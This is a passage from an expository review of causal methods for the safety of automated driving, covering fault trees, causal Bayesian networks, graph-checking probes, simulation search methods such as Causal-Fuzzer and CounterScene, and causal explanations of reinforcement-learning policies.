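Most companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Jang therefore compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and can include every company that reports crashes. A language model classified the written crash descriptions, and Jang compared 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers.

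Crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, by more than half. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. The language model identified the type of crash correctly in only 74% of the cases that Jang could check, and Jang could not check turning crashes. An upper bound that does not use the model's classifications still showed fewer turning crashes for driverless cars in most of the basic comparisons, but not after Jang reweighted the human data to match the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

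Such a comparison can easily go wrong when it treats towing as a sign of a serious crash, as analysts often do. Jang's full collection has 2,450 crashes of automated cars, including cars under human supervision. The reports list a tow for the automated car alone in 791 of these crashes, and a tow for the other vehicle in 159. Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators, who tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Counting every crash with a tow as severe made reversing crashes appear ten times as common, relative to other crashes, as among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crashes remained.

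Engineers cannot tell from a crash rate, even a correct one, why a car crashed or whether different software would have avoided the crash. To investigate, they can re-run recorded crashes in a simulator and change one thing at a time.

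## Safety analysis with causal graphs drawn by experts

Engineers can re-run a crash in a simulator only after it has happened. To find the causes of failures before a car goes on the road, they use diagrams that experts draw from their knowledge of the system.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Where causes join at an AND gate, all of them must occur to produce the event above, while at an OR gate any one is enough. The causes at the bottom of the tree are called basic events.

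Gansch and colleagues use a fault tree for a car with two sensors. The car misses an object only if both sensors miss it. Sensor 1 is at risk of missing an object if the object is small or largely hidden, and sensor 2 if traffic is heavy and the object is far away. Of all objects, 20% are small, 10% are largely hidden, 40% appear in heavy traffic and 30% are far away. If these conditions are independent, sensor 1 is at risk for 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of objects and sensor 2 for 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. A sensor at risk usually still detects the object. The published results imply that both sensors miss the object in 0.35% of the cases where both are at risk, so the car misses 0.28 × 0.12 × 0.0035 = 0.012% of objects, or about 12 in 100,000.

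Multiplying these numbers is correct only if the events are independent. Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of objects in fog and none in clear air, and a tenth of all objects appear in fog. Each sensor misses 1% of objects overall, so an engineer who assumes independence calculates that both miss 0.01%. But both miss 1% of the objects in fog, which is 0.1% of all objects, ten times the calculated figure.

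The engineer can correct this by making fog a basic event that feeds both branches of the tree, but that doesn't help when the basic events influence each other. For example, heavy traffic causes occlusion, as when a van blocks the view of a pedestrian, and small objects are easier to hide than large ones. When Gansch and colleagues allow for these influences, 6.2% of objects are largely hidden in heavy traffic, compared with 4% when the events are treated as independent.

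The gates are also too strict for sensors, because real detectors make some errors in all conditions. In this tree, sensor 2 misses objects only in heavy traffic, so removing heavy traffic would prevent every miss.

### From training data to hazard

Many safety analyses use a chain from fault to error to failure. In the earlier camera example, the fault is the loose cable, the error is the black image, and the failure is that the car does not brake.

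Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, extends this chain to trained networks. Suppose a pedestrian detector's training data contain few wheelchair users:

1. The gap in the data is the underlying cause. An unsuitable network architecture could be another.
2. The trained network is poor at recognizing wheelchair users, which is an insufficiency.
3. A wheelchair user crosses the road. This is the triggering condition that exposes the insufficiency.
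4. The network reports no pedestrian, which is an error.
5. Later checks do not catch the error, and the car fails to brake.

Burton lists measures that engineers can take during design or while the system is running. The table shows some of his examples for a pedestrian detector.

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalization | Incomplete specification | Balanced training data | Comparison with other sensors |
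| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the image | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates of robustness |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Overconfidence | Rescaling the confidence values | None |
| False alarm | Poor generalization | Change in the kinds of input | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The required quality of the network depends on how many of its errors the later checks catch. If it makes a dangerous error on one input in 10,000 and the checks catch 90% of these errors, one gets through on every 100,000 inputs on average. Burton notes that isolated errors are easier to filter out than several in a row, and that false alarms are easier to detect than missed objects. He therefore suggests accepting some extra false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

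The final requirement is that the system behaves acceptably on a large enough share of inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in use. Nobody knows these weights exactly for real traffic, and a test with the wrong mixture gives the wrong failure rate. If engineers tested the camera from the weather example on equal numbers of objects in sun, rain and snow, they would measure a miss rate of 7.2%, although the rate in use is 5.5%. Burton therefore wants evidence about individual insufficiencies and protective measures as well as an overall failure rate. His chain helps engineers organize that evidence, but it contains no probabilities and he does not test it on a working system.

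ISO 21448 uses the middle of this chain, from insufficiency and triggering condition to hazard. According to Burton, it also requires quantitative acceptance criteria. Gansch and colleagues say it recommends a variant of fault trees for the analysis, together with statistics on how often triggering conditions occur and System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe control actions. In 2022, while ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation, Burton proposed that it refer to a causal model like his. His paper predates the final specification, so it can't show whether the proposal was adopted.

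### Measuring the importance of each condition

Gansch and colleagues rebuilt their two-sensor example as a causal Bayesian network. Object size and traffic density affect occlusion. Object size and occlusion affect sensor 1, while traffic density and distance affect sensor 2. A final fusion step combines the two sensors' results. Most conditions now have three levels, such as no, partial and large occlusion, and each sensor can make errors at every level.

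The researchers drew the arrows themselves and invented the probabilities. They argue that experts should normally draw the arrows and the probabilities should come from data, because people are better at describing mechanisms than at estimating frequencies. They call for validation with data from a real system, possibly after a step with simulated data.

With their probabilities, the car misses 18.6 of every 100,000 objects. Three measures rank the conditions, each using a reference level that represents normal circumstances:

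- **Relative causal effect** = P(miss | do(condition = x)) / P(miss | do(condition = reference)). It gives the factor by which a condition raises the miss rate.
- **Risk reduction worth** = P(miss) / P(miss | condition = reference). It compares all objects with those recorded at the reference level.
- **Interventional risk reduction worth** = P(miss) / P(miss | do(condition = reference)). It gives the factor by which the miss rate would fall if somebody set the condition to the reference level for every object.

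| Condition | Reference | Relative causal effect | Risk reduction worth | Interventional version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | Normal size | 2.66 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Large occlusion | No occlusion | 3.95 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| Heavy traffic | Light traffic | 9.64 | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| Distant object | Close object | 5.36 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The last two columns differ only for occlusion, because it is the only condition with causes in the graph. Unoccluded objects are more often large and in light traffic, both of which make them easier to detect. The car misses 7.5 of every 100,000 objects recorded without occlusion, but it would miss 9.4 if all occlusion were removed and size and traffic stayed the same. Removing occlusion would therefore reduce misses by 49%, less than the 60% estimated from the correlation.

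Removing occlusion appears more useful than bringing all objects close when the two are compared by correlation (2.49 against 2.31), but it is less useful when they are compared by intervention (1.97 against 2.31). An engineer who relied on correlation and could address only one of the two would therefore choose occlusion, the less useful one.

If we keep the sensors' error rates but make occlusion independent of size and traffic, the total miss rate falls by only 6%, to 17.5 per 100,000 objects. In this example, assuming independence would harm the choice of remedy more than the estimate of overall risk. The fog example shows that it can also badly distort the total.

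### Pairs of conditions and separate paths

Gansch and colleagues also intervene on two conditions at once. Heavy traffic combined with large occlusion has the highest relative effect, 32.1. The car misses about 76 objects per 100,000 under this combination, compared with 2.4 in light traffic without occlusion.

The number is high because each condition weakens a different sensor. Large occlusion raises sensor 1's miss rate from 0.8% to 3.2%, and heavy traffic raises sensor 2's from 0.3% to 2.5%. The car usually misses an object only when both sensors do, so the two increases multiply. By contrast, small size and large occlusion both weaken sensor 1, and their combined effect is only 9.72.

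The researchers conclude that fusion is the most critical component and that improving it would greatly reduce misses. Their probabilities make this doubtful, because in nearly 99% of the car's misses, neither sensor has detected the object. Better fusion could help in those cases only if it used weak signals that the sensors had not counted as detections.

Heavy traffic impairs sensor 2 directly and hides objects from sensor 1. To separate these two causal paths, Gansch and colleagues calculate what would happen if one path responded to heavy traffic while the other responded to light traffic. This is a counterfactual question, because real traffic cannot be heavy and light at once.

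| Traffic level affecting occlusion | Traffic level affecting sensor 2 | Misses per 100,000 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 4.0 |
| Heavy | Light | 4.8 |
| Light | Heavy | 32.7 |
| Heavy | Heavy | 38.7 |

The path through sensor 2 alone accounts for 82% of the total increase, and the path through occlusion alone for 2%. The remaining 15% or so appears only when both paths are active, because the car misses an object hidden from sensor 1 mainly when sensor 2 misses it too. To make the car safer in heavy traffic, an engineer should therefore start with sensor 2.

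### Slippery roads and test scenarios

Koopmann and colleagues apply causal graphs to dangerous circumstances that any automated car might meet. Their main example is low friction between tyres and road, defined as a coefficient of friction of 0.4 or less. They ask four questions:

1. Does the graph explain how low friction arises?
2. How much of the measured danger does low friction explain?
3. How large is its causal effect on the danger?
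4. How much would a proposed safety rule reduce that effect?

One of their measures of danger is the brake threat number, the deceleration a car needs divided by the deceleration available. Suppose a car has to slow down at 5 m/s². If the friction coefficient is 0.8, about 7.8 m/s² is available and the number is 0.64. If it is 0.4, only 3.9 m/s² is available and the number is 1.3, so the car cannot brake hard enough. The researchers combine this number with a similar one for steering.

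For the second question, they calculate

share explained = 1 − (average danger under do(normal friction)) / (average danger now).

This is the interventional risk reduction worth in another form. Applied to the two-sensor example, it gives 1 − 1/1.97 = 49% for occlusion.

The answers are meant to support specific safety rules, such as not driving when at least 10 mm of rain falls per hour and the temperature is 0°C or below. A general rule, such as always keeping 5 m from other road users, might also lower average danger, but it would not stop a car from skidding on an empty icy road, and it would keep the car unnecessarily far from parked vehicles.

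Koopmann and colleagues drew the friction graph themselves, partly from published models of tyres and vehicle motion. It has about 40 variables, including weather, road surface, tyre type and planned steering. They used a program that applies the back-door criterion and found that adjusting for nine of the variables, including speed, tyre pressure and wheel slip, would be enough to estimate the effect of low friction. They expect to obtain all nine from the car's sensors, its planning software, satellite positioning or the tyre's markings.

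They did not collect these data, so the paper does not estimate how dangerous low friction is or test the graph against real driving. The graph does show what engineers would need to measure. It covers only one car with no other relevant traffic, because cars that react to each other would create loops in the graph.

Engineers can also use such a graph to choose test scenarios. *Causal Models to Support Scenario-Based Testing of ADAS* (Maier, Grabinger and colleagues, 2024) combines data from several sources into a structural causal model of a driver-assistance system and uses the model to choose scenarios. With the two-sensor network, a tester might begin with mostly hidden objects in heavy traffic. The tests would also partly check the model, since a scenario it predicts to be difficult may turn out to be easy. But testers who run only the scenarios a model ranks highly will not discover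 dangers that its builders left out.

A causal model also has to be updated when the car or its surroundings change. In *CausalOps*, Maier, Schlattl and colleagues (2023) propose a process for building, using and updating causal models within a company, and report a first automotive application in which experts supplied the knowledge. They acknowledge that interpreting the graph's arrows as cause and effect is a strong assumption.

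### Checking an expert's graph

If a graph is wrong, the calculations still produce precise numbers. Suppose that in the two-sensor example an expert forgot that small objects are easier to hide, and so adjusted only for traffic when estimating the benefit of removing occlusion. The estimate would be 2.23 instead of the correct 1.97. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

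A graph can also predict the right frequencies and still be wrong. Koopmann and colleagues constructed an example in which an expert's model gave heavy rain the wrong causes but matched exactly how often it occurred in an invented "reality". A measure that compared only this frequency showed no difference between the model and the "reality", while two measures that also included relations between variables did. The researchers recommend using all such measures to guide experts, not as pass-or-fail tests.

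Engineers who work without a causal graph still make causal assumptions that could be wrong. An engineer who uses a fault tree with independent basic events assumes that no arrows connect them, and one who acts on a raw correlation assumes that there is no confounding. With an explicit graph, colleagues can at least see each assumption and dispute it.

They can also test some assumptions against data. If size had no effect on occlusion, small and large objects in similar traffic would be equally likely to be mostly hidden. In the two-sensor example, 17% of small objects and 3% of large ones are mostly hidden, so a few hundred records would probably be enough to reveal that the graph is missing an arrow from size to occlusion. They could also detect an arrow drawn backwards from occlusion to traffic in this example, because it would imply a correlation between size and traffic that isn't in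 the data.

These tests depend on missing arrows, so they cannot check a triangle like the one connecting weather, light and misses. *Quantitative probing* (Grünbaum, Stern and Lang, 2023) points out that checks on observed data also cannot distinguish between graphs that imply the same independencies.

Their alternative is to test the model on effects that experts already know. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much a sprinkler increases the chance that a lawn is slippery. Before building the model, the analyst writes down two expectations, called probes: the sprinkler makes the lawn wetter, and a wetter lawn is more slippery. With the correct graph, both estimated effects were positive, and the estimated effect of the sprinkler on slipperiness was 0.52. When the researchers deliberately gave the program a graph with reversed arrows, it estimated that the sprinkler had no effect on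 wetness. The first probe therefore failed, which showed that something was wrong, although the second still passed.

Grünbaum and colleagues then tried this on random systems with seven yes-or-no variables. They gave an algorithm 1,000 records and 30% of the true arrows, rounded down, and had it find the rest. They used 24 known effects as probes, and a probe passed if its estimate was within 0.1 of the true value. Of 2,200 runs, 814 stopped because of problems that needed manual attention. In the other 1,386, the average error in the effect of interest fell as more probes passed.

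In 15 runs, every probe passed but the estimate of interest was still wrong by at least 0.2. In many of these runs, the variables were split into unconnected groups, so probes in one group could not detect errors in another. The same failure occurred in four of the 656 runs where all the variables were connected.

The tolerance would need to be much stricter for safety work. In the two-sensor example, heavy traffic raises the probability of a miss by only 0.00035, so with a tolerance of 0.1, a model that showed no effect would pass. Probes could instead test the ratio or direction of an effect. For example, a probe might check an engineer's expectation that greater distance never improves detection. It would flag the invented probabilities of Gansch and colleagues, in which moving an object further away in light traffic lowers the miss rate by 24%.

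Probes are less convincing if they come from the people who drew the graph, since the same misunderstanding could affect both the graph and the probes. An effect measured in a separate experiment is a better test. After engineers use a failed probe to correct the model, they need new probes to check the corrected version.

Simulators allow more direct tests, because engineers can change one condition and leave the others alone. To check the arrow from occlusion to sensor 1, they could simulate 2,000 objects without occlusion and 2,000 with large occlusion. The two-sensor model predicts that the sensor would miss about 16 and 64 of them, a difference that is easy to detect. Testing the whole system takes many more runs, since even 100,000 objects in each group would produce only about 9 and 37 misses. That many runs can be expensive, and *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden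 and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) gives high computing costs as one reason such software is hard to test. The paper also reports that causal inference has already helped with testing autonomous driving systems.

A simulated intervention shows what causes what in the simulator. If the simulator leaves out black ice or its effect on friction, the test will not reveal a mistake about icy roads. Koopmann and colleagues say that researchers have no generally accepted measure of when a simulator is realistic enough, so they want engineers to check the graph against real driving data before using simulation to test safety rules.

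They also suggest a consistency check. If two different sets of variables both satisfy the back-door criterion, adjusting for either should give the same effect. A clear difference in simulated data suggests that the simulator does not follow the graph. The check does not show whether the simulator or the graph is wrong, and it can miss a confounder absent from both.

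## Simulation tests that intervene on a system or its surroundings

Engineers can use simulated interventions to check an expert's graph and to find failures nobody had thought of. But a scenario with a dozen adjustable settings has more combinations than anyone can simulate, so engineers must choose which to run.

### Physics in place of missing data

In *AI + Safety* (2018), Agrell, Hafver and Pedersen propose a way to choose. They wrote the paper for DNV, which sells assurance for ships, offshore structures and other safety-critical systems. They conclude that such systems need experts' causal knowledge as well as data, a view that also benefits DNV's business.

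A model trained on records can predict only cases that resemble them. Catastrophes are rare, partly because engineers design systems to avoid them, so the records contain few or none. Agrell and colleagues therefore want to use known physics to supply the missing cases. They give the example of golf on the moon. On Earth, the pitching wedge gives the shortest shots because it launches the ball steeply. According to the equations of flight, it would give the longest shots on the moon, where there is almost no air to lift or slow the ball. Shots recorded on Earth would not reveal this, however many there were, but they do show how much a golfer's swing varies, which cannot be calculated from the equations.

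A detailed physical simulation can take days, so a control system can't wait for one in an emergency. The proposed procedure does the slow work in advance:

1. Run the simulator at a few scattered settings.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation that matches those runs exactly and gives an uncertainty for every other setting.
3. Use the surrogate to choose the most informative setting for the next run.
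4. Add the result, refit the surrogate and repeat.

For safety, the most informative settings lie near the boundary between success and failure. Suppose a car must stop within 40 m, and the surrogate predicts stopping distances of 20 m for one untested setting and 38 m for another, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. The chance of exceeding 40 m is negligible in the first case and about 16% in the second, so the engineer should simulate the second. Simulating a setting with a predicted distance of 60 m would also provide little information, since the car would almost certainly fail.

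This choice relies on the surrogate's estimate of its uncertainty. If a narrow region of failure lies between runs that all went well, the surrogate may predict success there with low uncertainty, and the procedure will not test that region. Agrell and colleagues therefore recommend spreading some of the runs across the whole range.

They also recommend imposing known limits on the surrogate. It can be bounded (never above a certain value), monotone (always rising or always falling) or convex (rising ever more steeply, for example). Suppose simulated stopping distances are 7 m at 10 m/s, 29 m at 20 m/s and 64 m at 30 m/s. Without limits, a flexible model could predict any distance at 25 m/s. If the distance must rise with speed, the prediction must lie between 29 and 64 m. If the curve must also be convex, the prediction must lie between 40 and 46.5 m.

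A false constraint makes the surrogate give wrong predictions with higher confidence. In the earlier camera example, the miss rate in sunshine fell from low to medium light and rose again in high light, so a surrogate forced to be monotone in light level could not reproduce it.

### A car that tips before it skids

In 1997 a Swedish magazine found that the new Mercedes-Benz A-Class could roll over at fairly low speed in the "moose test", a sudden swerve around an obstacle. Mercedes recalled the cars it had sold, stopped sales for three months and changed the chassis and suspension. Agrell and colleagues argue that simple physics could have exposed the danger before anyone built the car.

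In a turn of radius r at speed v, the tyres must supply a sideways force of mv²/r, where m is the car's mass. They can supply at most μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The car therefore skids when v² exceeds μgr. The same sideways force tends to tip the car over its outer wheels, while its weight holds it down. If h is the height of the centre of mass and b is half the track width, the car tips when v² exceeds gr × b/h. It tips before it skids if

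b/h < μ.

Take an invented car with b = 0.75 m, which can carry a load on its roof.

| Height of centre of mass | b/h | Friction 0.7 | Friction 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m (no load) | 1.25 | Skids | Skids |
| 0.9 m (roof load) | 0.83 | Skids | Tips |

In a turn of 20 m radius, the loaded car would tip on the high-friction road at about 46 km/h. An engineer who started from the unloaded car on the low-friction road and changed one thing at a time would never see this rollover. Agrell and colleagues criticise one-at-a-time testing because it can miss such combinations. Tests that concentrated on slippery surfaces would also miss the rollover, because it happens on the high-friction road.

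Agrell and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes a rigid car in a steady turn. In a moose test, the car swerves one way and then back, and a car that rocks on its suspension can tip at a speed that is safe according to the formula. A simulation that didn't model the suspension could therefore have shown the A-Class passing the test.

The paper demonstrates the search procedure only on an invented function with two inputs. DNV's *Correlation is not Causation!* announces a later project, RaPiD, which will combine physical and data-driven models, with aims that include faster simulations and a better choice of scenarios. DNV, the research organisation SINTEF and the firm Dr. Techn. Olav Olsen received 14 million Norwegian kroner for the project. The announcement contains no results, so it adds no evidence that the procedure finds failures other methods miss.

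### Searching for dangerous traffic

Traffic has no equation as simple as the one for rollover, because the danger depends on what several road users do. Some researchers use a causal graph to direct the search instead. *CausalAF* (2021) builds the graph into a network that generates scenarios, and uses masks to make the objects in them follow the graph. If a pedestrian is dangerous only because a parked van hides her, for example, the network need not try vans parked elsewhere. In three kinds of traffic scene, it reportedly needed much less optimization to produce dangerous scenarios. Training on those scenarios also made driving algorithms more robust.

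Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) learn the causal graph from the simulated drives in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their Causal-Fuzzer is a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters another program's inputs to make it fail. After each drive, it describes every moment with 39 yes-or-no variables. Of these, 32 record which areas around the car contain another vehicle, five record what the car is doing, and two record whether a collision has occurred and who caused it. A standard algorithm then fits a causal graph to these variables.

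The fuzzer keeps a scenario for further alteration if its graph contains a new combination of arrows. Half the time, it chooses which vehicles to alter at random. Otherwise, it uses the graph to favour those with the largest estimated effects. In one scene, the estimates were 0.73 for a car in the next lane and 0.04 for an oncoming one, so when using the estimates, the fuzzer would choose the first car about 18 times as often.

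Tang and colleagues tested their search method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared it with three other search methods. The table shows the average number of violations in two ten-hour runs. A violation is a collision or a failure to reach the destination.

| Manoeuvre | Random | AV-Fuzzer | DoppelTest | Causal-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 7.0 | 39.5 | 77.0 | 110.0 |
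| Changing lanes | 3.0 | 34.5 | 55.0 | 67.0 |
| Crossing a junction | 16.5 | 53.0 | 10.0 | 148.5 |
| Turning left | 3.5 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 68.0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 36.4 | 42.4 | 98.4 |

Causal-Fuzzer found the most violations in all four manoeuvres, although two runs each are too few to show how much the counts vary by chance. The counts include collisions that another vehicle caused, so not every violation is Apollo's mistake. In the paper's illustration, a car drives into Apollo from behind.

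Many of the violations resemble one another, so the paper also counts the distinct combinations of arrows that lead to a violation. Causal-Fuzzer found 12.9 on average, 91% more than the 6.8 found by AV-Fuzzer, the best competitor. The paper reports an improvement of 134% over the best competitor, but it calculates this from DoppelTest's 5.5. The measure also favours Causal-Fuzzer, because it is the only method that searches for new combinations of arrows.

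The paper reports that Causal-Fuzzer needed 32 scenarios on average to find the first failure, compared with 72 for the next best method. Most of that gap comes from lane-following, where Causal-Fuzzer needed 7.5 and DoppelTest needed 147. In lane-changing, however, Causal-Fuzzer needed 69 and AV-Fuzzer only 27.

The graph may not be a correct causal graph, because the algorithm assumes linear equations with continuous noise, which yes-or-no variables cannot satisfy. It still helped the search, since the average number of violations fell from 98.4 to 52.6 when Tang and colleagues altered vehicles at random and kept the rest of the method. The estimated effects might have helped only because they are larger for nearby vehicles, and the comparison did not include a fuzzer that always alters the nearest one. A simulator could measure a vehicle's effect directly by removing the vehicle and rerunning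 the scene.

### Changing one road user

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start from a recorded scene in which nothing went wrong and ask whose behaviour kept it safe. Where two paths cross, they score each road user by

danger = relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5 s).

A van with a relative speed of 10 m/s that reaches the crossing point two seconds after the car scores 10 / 2.5 = 4. A cyclist with a relative speed of 6 m/s who arrives half a second after the car scores 6 / 1 = 6, so the program chooses the cyclist. It then steers only the cyclist towards the crossing point and closes the gap in arrival times. A network trained on recorded traffic generates everyone's movements, so the others can react.

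The researchers compared CounterScene with five other generators on 100 scenes from nuScenes, the dataset behind the driving benchmark described earlier. For each scene, every method produced 16 versions and kept the most dangerous one. The researchers then applied most of the methods to another dataset, nuPlan, without retraining them. Deviation is the average distance between the generated and recorded paths.

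| Generator | Collisions, nuScenes, 8–10 s | Deviation, nuScenes, 8–10 s | Collisions, nuPlan, 3 s | Collisions, nuPlan, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 2.0% | 2.48 m | 5.1% | 18.2% |
| CTG++ | 3.7% | 2.96 m | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| CCDiff | 12.3% | 2.09 m | 14.1% | 40.2% |
| VAE | 13.3% | 3.09 m | – | – |
| STRIVE | 15.3% | 2.72 m | 4.0% | 23.2% |
| CounterScene | 22.7% | 1.88 m | 5.4% | 40.2% |

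Jing and colleagues compare their 22.7% with 12.3% for CCDiff, which they call the strongest baseline, although STRIVE caused more collisions than CCDiff. On nuPlan, CounterScene caused fewer collisions than CCDiff at first and matched it only after seven seconds. CounterScene's paths stayed closer to the recorded ones throughout. The researchers treat this as a sign of realism, but it may be partly because CounterScene steers only one road user.

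A separate test compared four ways of choosing the road user, with the same generator each time. Choosing by the causal score led to collisions in 11.0% of scenes, choosing at random in 10.0%, choosing the nearest road user in 9.5% and choosing by time to collision in 8.0%. With 100 scenes, these differences are too small to show that the causal choice produces more collisions. It had a much clearer effect on the paths, which deviated 28% less than with the next best choice. Forcing a collision apparently requires more unusual driving when the road user is poorly chosen.

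### Recorded crashes with a different driver

Dangerous scenarios can also come from past crashes. Investigators reconstruct a crash, put the automated driver in one of the cars, and rerun it in simulation. This answers a counterfactual question, like the one about the missed cyclist, and reconstructing the crash corresponds to inferring the noise.

Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, used 143 filmed crashes in China between two passenger vehicles. Rear-end crashes were the most common type, and Zhou described them with four numbers: the speed of each car, the distance between them and the braking of the front car. Zhou combined the values seen in the crashes to produce 60,480 scenarios on a dry, straight road in daylight. Apollo drove the rear car, while the front car followed a preset path.

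Zhou's method searches for the crashes without running every scenario by changing one scenario slightly to produce the next. It always accepts a more dangerous scenario and sometimes accepts a safer one to avoid getting stuck among similar crashes.

| Search method | Tests that ended in a crash | Share of all known crash scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.4% | 25% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77% |
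| Zhou's method, simplified | 13.6% | 78% |
| Zhou's method, full | 23.0% | 97% |

"Known" crash scenarios are those that at least one of the four methods found. The random tests can be used to estimate how many remained unknown. If 4.4% of all 60,480 scenarios end in a crash, there are about 2,640 crash scenarios. The full method found about 2,530 of them in 11,000 tests, so it probably missed few. The paper also reports 11,000 random tests, but these covered about a quarter of every category of scenario, which would take about 15,000 tests.

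Zhou gave every combination equal weight, so these percentages are not Apollo's crash rates in traffic. They also do not show whether Apollo drives better or worse than a person. In the hardest combination, Apollo travels at 16.5 m/s, 13.5 m behind a car moving at 5.5 m/s and slowing by 1.85 m/s². Braking immediately at about 6.3 m/s² would barely prevent a crash. A driver who took one second to react would by then be 1.6 m from the other car and closing at nearly 13 m/s, so even an attentive person would probably crash.

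A fair test therefore needs a human reference model, a simulated human driver who faces the same scene. Zhou's study doesn't have one. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses two kinds. One gives a single response, so the simulated driver either crashes or doesn't. The other covers a range of human responses and gives a probability of crashing.

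Even with a reference model, crashes are a biased sample of driving. The people involved in every recorded crash failed to avoid it, so an automated driver can only equal or improve on their record on these crashes. The sample leaves out cases that people handle easily but the software does not.

Waymo also simulates cases in which a trained operator took over from the software and no crash occurred. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that these simulations use the real movements of everyone involved up to the takeover, then predict the next few seconds as if the software had kept control. They can show a crash that the operator prevented. These simulations can be much more realistic than invented scenes because only the predicted seconds depend on a model. However, those seconds include the ones that determine whether there is a crash, and the paper says that models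 of human behavior still need refinement.

### How simulated road users behave

All these tests depend on what other road users do after the intervention. In Zhou's scenarios, the front car never reacts to Apollo, which matters little because drivers rarely respond to the car behind. But no third car follows Apollo, so an automated driver could pass every test by braking as hard as possible without being hit from behind. CounterScene lets other road users react, but its network learned from ordinary traffic, which contains few examples of how people respond when someone cuts across their path.

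Estimating a crash rate is even harder, because simulated people must also make mistakes as often as real people. The standard formulas for following a car and changing lanes describe competent driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore adds human errors, mainly inattention, to simulated traffic. Its successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), adjusts the probability of each error until the mix of simulated crashes matches real crash statistics.

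The adjustment assumes that the rate of crashes from an error is proportional to how often people make it. This is reasonable if one person's lapse is enough to cause a crash. But if a crash requires two drivers to be inattentive at once, doubling the probability of inattention quadruples the rate of such crashes. A simulation that matches today's crashes also does not show how people would behave around an automated car, which may brake or wait when they expect it to go.

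A simulator can also model the physical world incorrectly. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real driving the reality gap, the subject of *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). Waymo uses closed-course tests to check the assumptions in its simulations about its own cars, but these tests cannot provide the same check on assumptions about how members of the public behave.

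### Interventions on the learned policy

The tests described so far change the car's surroundings and record whether it fails. Engineers can also change the actions of the learned driver, or policy, to find out why it fails. A single drive or game involves thousands of numbers, so engineers need a summary of which changes matter.

*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) illustrates such a summary with weights joined by springs. Predicting how each weight moves requires a full simulation, but the final speed of their centre of mass depends only on the total push they receive. If two 1 kg weights receive pushes of 3 and 1 newton-seconds, the centre of mass speeds up by 4 / 2 = 2 m/s, whichever weight gets the larger push. The total push is therefore a good summary, while the push on the first weight alone is a bad one, because pushing the second weight would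 change the speed but not that summary.

The method learns two summaries, one of the system's variables and one of the interventions, together with a simple model in which the first summary causes the outcome. It minimizes the consistency loss:

loss = average of D(result of intervening and then summarizing, prediction of the simple model for the summarized intervention).

D measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero if they are identical. Kekić and colleagues chose to average D over randomly selected interventions rather than use the worst case. This is a drawback for safety work because a rare intervention with a badly predicted effect adds little to the average.

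In the original version, both summaries were weighted sums. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) allows nonlinear functions and applies the method to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers add a small random shift to every action the policy chooses, record the total reward, and learn which features of the episode explain it. They prove that, for a certain class of systems, a summary with zero loss is unique apart from its scale and offset. The proof does not guarantee that such a summary exists, but the method found it in ten artificial systems that had one.

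One test used a pendulum that a weak motor must swing up and balance. The summary showed that one policy earned higher rewards when it swung the pendulum clockwise from the right than anticlockwise from the left. The task is symmetrical, so this was a flaw in the policy. Because the starting positions were random, the comparison was fair without further intervention. For a second policy, the summary indicated that more negative torque late in the episode would help. Recordings confirmed that this policy often let the upright pendulum tip over and then swung it through a full circle to recover.

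The other test used a simulated robot arm that returns table tennis balls. Rewards were low when the arm swung forward too early, and when balls travelled far towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The researchers checked this against 400 balls the robot had missed. More had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner.

The researchers shifted the actions slightly and left the surroundings alone, so these explanations would miss a weakness that appears only after a large departure from normal behaviour, or with a worn joint. Their summaries also use measured quantities such as angles and speeds. A policy that works from camera images, as many driving systems do, would first need a way to turn the images into such quantities.
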